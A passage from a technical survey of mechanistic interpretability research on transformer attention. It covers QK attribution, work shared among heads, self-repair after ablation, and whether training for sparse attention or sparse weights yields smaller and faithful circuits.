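Finding out why a head attends to a token requires examining the QK circuit. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) does this with QK attribution. The method first uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each internal vector as a sum of a few features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal space that ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as "first name" or "correct answer".

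Because the score is linear in each of the two vectors, it splits into a sum over pairs of features:

s_j = (1/√d) Σ_m Σ_n f_m g_n (u_mᵀ W_QK u_n) + remaining terms

Here f_m is the strength of feature m at the current position, g_n is the strength of feature n at position j, and u_m and u_n are their directions. The remaining terms cover biases and whatever the features don't capture. With 50 active features at each position, there are 2,500 pairs, which the method ranks by size.

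Several pairs of features can contribute independently to the same attention score. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a second "Aunt Mary" in a text about "Aunt Mary Sue", one pair matches "Mary" with a feature for the token after "Mary". Another matches features for the name of an aunt or uncle. The attention pattern combines both contributions into one number.

Kamath and colleagues used the method to study how the model answers whether a banana is yellow. They found some heads that attend from the colour to "banana" when the colour fits, and others that do so when it clashes, as with a red banana. A large weight on "banana" therefore indicates a match in the first kind of head and a clash in the second. In the question about a yellow banana, they weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only in the input to these heads' queries. The first kind of head attended less to "banana",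 the second kind attended more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This is good evidence that the features affect the answer through these heads' attention.

The method explains a token's score, but the token's weight also depends on the scores of the other tokens. The list of contributions to a token's score is the same whether that token gets nearly all the weight or almost none. The list can include large terms that have no effect on the weights because they add the same amount to every token's score. Kamath and colleagues can compute the attributions for all the competing tokens, but finding the ones that matter still takes manual inspection. Luger and colleagues note that an analysis of one pair of tokens would miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B".

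The choice of features also matters. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) searches the space of queries and keys directly for small groups of dimensions that correspond to a concept, such as a category of meaning. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that the features that determine a head's score need not be the ones that determine its effect on the output. A complete explanation of a head therefore needs an analysis of both its query-key circuit and its output-value circuit.

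### Computation shared among heads

All of this assumes that one head is the right unit to study. Heads in the same layer add their outputs together, so they can jointly carry out a computation that isn't visible in any single head's pattern. Suppose one head splits its weight evenly between tokens A and B. A second head, whose OV circuit is the negative of the first's, splits its weight evenly between B and a sink whose value vector is zero. The two contributions from B cancel, so the layer passes on information only from A, even though both heads put half their weight on B.

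Several studies suggest that real models share computations among heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a simplified substitute for an attention layer in which each feature could move between positions through any combination of heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the substitute typically needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate, and the features were harder to interpret. They describe these results as preliminary. He and colleagues built a substitute for attention in two open models, and about a quarter of its units corresponded to several original heads. One unit that continues phrases with "you" was split almost equally between two heads.

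*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a model's weight matrices into components and finds that the components in attention layers usually span several heads. This holds even for attention to the previous token, which researchers often attribute to a single head.

Luger and colleagues, by contrast, know of no confirmed case in a real language model, but they set a stricter standard. The behaviour must be hard to interpret in any one head and become clear only when several are viewed together. The two heads behind the "you" unit wouldn't qualify, because each is recognisable as an induction head by itself. It is therefore fairly well established that heads share work, but less clear how often this makes individual patterns misleading.

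### When the rest of the model compensates

Removing a head to check what it does can be misleading, because the rest of the model can compensate for the removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, later parts restored about 70% of the lost support for the original answer. Some of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before, and the rest came from feed-forward blocks that reduced the leading answer's score less than they normally do.

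Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that the same thing happens with single heads on ordinary text. They compare a head's direct effect (what its output adds to the final score of the right next token) with how far that score falls when they replace the head's output with its output on an unrelated text. If the direct effect is 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3.

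Normalisation alone may account for 30% of this compensation. The model rescales its final vector to a standard size, so if removing a head makes the vector shorter, everything left in it is scaled up. If the right token has a score of 15 and the rescaling factor rises by 2%, the score rises by 0.3, which is enough to produce the result in the example without any other head changing its behaviour.

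Compensation also affects experiments that change features instead of removing heads. To stop the model from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", a name from earlier in the prompt, Kamath and colleagues had to suppress the relevant feature in roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that later heads had been compensating. Freezing the rest of the model helps to show what a head contributed to the original answer, but testing whether the model can do without that head requires letting the rest respond.

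Rushing and Nanda found that the amount of compensation for removing the same head varies greatly from token to token, so one can't correct the results of removal by a fixed percentage. Sometimes the compensation exceeds the head's original effect, so that removing a helpful head makes the right answer more likely.

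## Whether training for sparser attention makes models easier to interpret

Ordinary training lowers prediction error but does nothing to keep a model's computation simple, so a single task can be spread over many heads and information from one token over many positions. Some researchers have therefore trained models to attend to fewer tokens, hoping that fewer connections will be easier to explain.

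### An objection from 2021

Early attempts replaced softmax with sparsemax, which gives many tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this made it easier to identify the words behind a prediction. Its models are small text classifiers that end in one attention step, like those in the dispute over attention as explanation. An encoder, either an LSTM or a two-layer transformer with one head, produces the word vectors.

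Sparse attention made it clearer which vectors mattered. For the LSTM on IMDb reviews, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between attention weights and the gradients for the vectors rose from 0.77 to 0.98. Part of this rise is automatic, because a vector with zero weight contributes nothing to the average. But the correlation with the gradients for the words fell from 0.36 to 0.31, and in the transformer it fell from 0.67 to 0.44. Each vector contained information from many words, effectively about 40 in a review of average length, judging by the entropy of the words' influence. This number was similar with softmax and sparsemax.

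Meister and colleagues suspect that sparse attention makes the encoder spread information over more vectors, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between attention weights and the words' gradients fell in only four of six comparisons. Some of that decline may come from the measure, a version of Kendall's τ that can't reach 1 when many words tie in one ranking but not in the other. If 90 of 100 words have an attention weight of zero, it can't exceed 0.44. They also write that influence spreads over more words as attention becomes sparser, but under their own definition of the sparsity setting, the correlations they report imply the opposite. They mention a contrary result by Treviso and Martins (2020), who found that sparser attention made their explanations more useful.

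The simpler part of the objection still holds. Zeros in the last attention step can't undo the mixing of information in earlier layers.

### A gate on every attention edge

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, restrict attention in every layer, and so limit the mixing itself. They start from a trained language model and continue training it with a gate on each attention edge, meaning each connection from one token to another in one head. For query i and key j, the gate is a random yes-or-no choice:

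A_ij ~ Bernoulli(σ(q_i·k_j))

The gate is open (A_ij = 1) with probability σ(q_i·k_j), where σ is the sigmoid function, and otherwise closed (A_ij = 0). The head's output is then

o_i = Σ_j A_ij a_ij v_j

where a_ij is the ordinary softmax weight. A closed gate removes a token's term completely. The remaining weights keep their size, so a head can add nothing by closing all its gates. (A yes-or-no choice has no useful gradient, so training uses a standard smooth approximation to it.)

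The penalty is the expected number of open gates, the sum of σ(q_i·k_j) over all pairs of tokens. Penalising the softmax weights directly wouldn't remove any edges. Their sum is always one, so a penalty on the sum has no effect, and a penalty on their entropy can make small weights smaller but never zero. A weight of 0.001 still lets information through, and the model could make up for the small weight with a value vector a thousand times as long.

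The gates come from *SPARTAN* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers about models that predict how a set of objects will change. *SPARTAN* notes that a model with ordinary attention can predict well while still attending to irrelevant objects. If training penalizes connections, keeping an unnecessary one raises the training loss, but removing a necessary one increases the prediction error.

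Draye and colleagues also had to decide how strong the penalty should be. They set a target L* for the prediction loss L, close to the original model's loss, and solve

minimise Σ_l E|A_l| subject to L ≤ L*

where E|A_l| is the expected number of open gates in layer l. In practice, training minimises Σ_l E|A_l| + λ(L − L*) and adjusts λ as it goes. When the loss is below the target, λ falls and the penalty on edges counts for more. When the loss is above the target, λ rises until the model recovers.

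A small model trained on two-digit addition shows the intended effect of the sparsity penalty. The model solves the task without the penalty, but its attention is spread widely over the digits. When the penalty is added, each digit of the answer attends in the first layer to the digits that must be added to produce it, and in the second layer to the carry when there is one.

### How many edges remain

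After this training, GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its edges, and OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, kept 0.44%. The target losses were slightly higher than the original losses, at 3.50 compared with 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 compared with 2.25 for OLMo. These differences correspond to perplexity increases of about 2% and 4%, respectively. OLMo's scores on several benchmarks also stayed close to the original model's.

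These percentages mean little without the length of the text. It also matters whether they are shares of all pairs of tokens or only of the pairs that the causal mask allows, which are about half. The table converts them both ways. Its last row comes from a preliminary test on longer texts:

| Model | Tokens in training texts | Open edges | Edges per query and head, if the share is of allowed pairs | If the share is of all pairs |
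|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 0.22% | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| OLMo-7B | 512 | 0.44% | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | about 0.4% | 16 | 33 |

Draye and colleagues' phrase "far fewer than one active edge per query" fits GPT-2 under either way of counting, so it doesn't show which one they used. It doesn't fit OLMo under either at the full training length. In the sparse GPT-2, most heads pass on nothing at most positions, and all 144 heads together have only about 10 to 20 open edges per token. OLMo's 1,024 heads together still have about 1,200 to 2,300 open edges per token, which is far too many to read one by one.

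The Llama model did as well as an equally trained dense version on two tests of finding a hidden item, with about 92% right on each. This kind of sparse attention can therefore work beyond short texts. But the Llama model has about 15 times as many open edges per query as OLMo, even though the share of edges left open is about the same. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that a small share of open edges doesn't guarantee a readable attention row in a long text.

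The gates also greatly weaken the attention sink. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token drops sharply after the third layer and is close to zero from the sixth layer on. This fits the earlier evidence that sinks depend on attention weights having to sum to a fixed total.

### Fewer heads and fewer connections

To measure circuit size, Draye and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of patching each one. They kept the top heads, froze the rest, and counted how many were needed to recover 90% of the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one. On a copying task, which relies on induction heads, this took 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse one.

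The other tasks were of three kinds. In one, Mary and John go to a park, Mary gives a ball to someone, and the model must name John. In another, an event lasts from 1363 to "13" followed by two missing digits, and the model must fill in a number above 63. In the third, used only for OLMo, the model must give the right argument name in a function's documentation. Across these tasks, the original models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the sparse ones and 5.4 to 97 times as many edges, which in these circuits connect heads rather than tokens.

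The advantage is larger when a circuit has to explain one prompt than when it has to explain a whole task. In the first version of the paper, which tested GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion parameters, the original models needed 50 to 100 times as many edges as the sparser ones for a single prompt, and 20 to 50 times as many for one circuit that covered hundreds of prompts. Some of the edges that matter therefore vary from prompt to prompt.

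The head counts are more informative than the connection counts. Training that closes nearly all the gates is bound to reduce the number of connections between heads, because a closed gate can't carry any effect. The penalty isn't based on the number of heads, which fell much less.

Draye and colleagues also traced the effects of individual features in GPT-2. They used cross-layer transcoders, which are networks that approximate the feed-forward blocks with a small number of active features, and measured which parts of attention carried one feature's effect on another. In ten examples, accounting for 90% of these effects took on average 16.1 times as many query-key pairs and 3.4 times as many heads in the original model as in the sparse one. Closed gates have an effect of exactly zero, so the program could skip them, which cut the analysis of one example from hours to minutes.

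One example is the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", which the model continues with "small". In the sparse model, five heads carry 80% of the effect from features for "large" to the answer, compared with more than forty in the original. All five attend from the end of the prompt to "large". QK attribution shows that their keys respond to features for size and for opposites, and their queries to features for words in quotation marks. The heads' value and output matrices then turn "large" into "small". Five heads make for a much more manageable explanation than forty, but the full graph for this short prompt still has 82 features after pruning.

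### A simpler model may be a different model

A circuit in the sparse model may not exist in the original. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2, 40–50% were the same. For individual attention edges, the overlap was only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. They don't consider this a failure, because they aim to reorganise the computation rather than preserve it.

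Barez and colleagues take the result to suggest that many attention patterns are redundant noise, but that doesn't follow for the original models. When Draye and colleagues kept only the largest weights in those models without retraining, predictions became much worse. The smaller weights therefore mattered in the original models, and the sparse models learned to work without them during training.

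Anyone who uses the sparse model in place of the original can study it directly. For the original model, a sparse circuit is only a hypothesis, which researchers can test by patching the original's heads. Replacing the original is also demanding. Training OLMo to attend sparsely took two weeks on a single GPU, with texts a quarter as long as OLMo can normally read, and nobody seems to have tried it on a model with more than 7 billion parameters. The training doesn't make attention faster, because the program still computes every score. The survey by Barez and colleagues, which Draye co-wrote, names no other research on attention-sparse training except *SPARTAN*, so the results for language models still lack an independent replication.

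Weight-sparse training simplifies the model's parameters instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code with as few as one in 1,000 weights nonzero. Zero weights limit which parts of the network can ever affect one another, whereas attention gates limit which tokens exchange information in a particular text. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss. Removing everything outside a circuit left performance on its task intact, while removing only the circuit severely damaged it. But these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, while Draye and colleagues' method can start from an existing model. To explain existing models, Gao and colleagues trained "bridges" that translate between the internal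 vectors of a sparse and a dense model. In two early tests, changing a feature in the sparse model, such as the type of an opening quotation mark, shifted the dense model's prediction as expected.

### Whether a smaller circuit is a better explanation

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main comparison on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks, with mixed results on a third. Drori then searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the next word must be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, although the model had not been trained on this task. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

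In another circuit, a head spread its attention evenly over the text, while the same head in the full model attended strongly to the name. The circuit worked without selective attention because its remaining value vectors were large only at names. It was small, readable and accurate, but it left out the selective attention that was an important part of what the model did.

Drori blames the pruning method, which searches directly for any small set of nodes with a low loss, and draws no conclusion about weight-sparse training itself. Draye and colleagues rank heads by their individual effects, which makes such accidents less likely, but their head counts still show only that a few heads are enough when the rest are frozen. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also requires the reverse test, in which removing the circuit should do about as much damage as removing everything.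 It mainly finds that even ordinary dense models have small circuits if the nodes are individual neurons, so circuit size depends partly on which units are counted.

Removing weights from a trained network doesn't necessarily make its circuits smaller. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), pruning a transformer that classifies images split its weights into more separate groups, but the circuits for different classes became no smaller and shared just as many parts.

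In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights instead of circuits. They set one feed-forward weight at a time to zero, had a language model describe where in a text this changed the predictions, and checked the description on new text. A short description held up reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two weight-sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. This supports the claim that sparse training helps interpretability, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short description that held up reliably.

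Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability, and one of their circuits is a better test of whether sparser attention helps. The circuit determines whether a list in a program needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The first head's attention is almost uniform, yet its role is clear. A penalty on attention edges would discourage such a head, because averaging over a thousand tokens requires a thousand edges.

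Gao and colleagues used this explanation to predict that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close only one bracket. They also predicted that unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment would make it close two brackets after a simple list. Both predictions were right for the full sparse model, and long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. Researchers could test the circuit for "large" and "small" in the same way, by using it to predict a prompt on which the sparse GPT-2 will name the wrong opposite.
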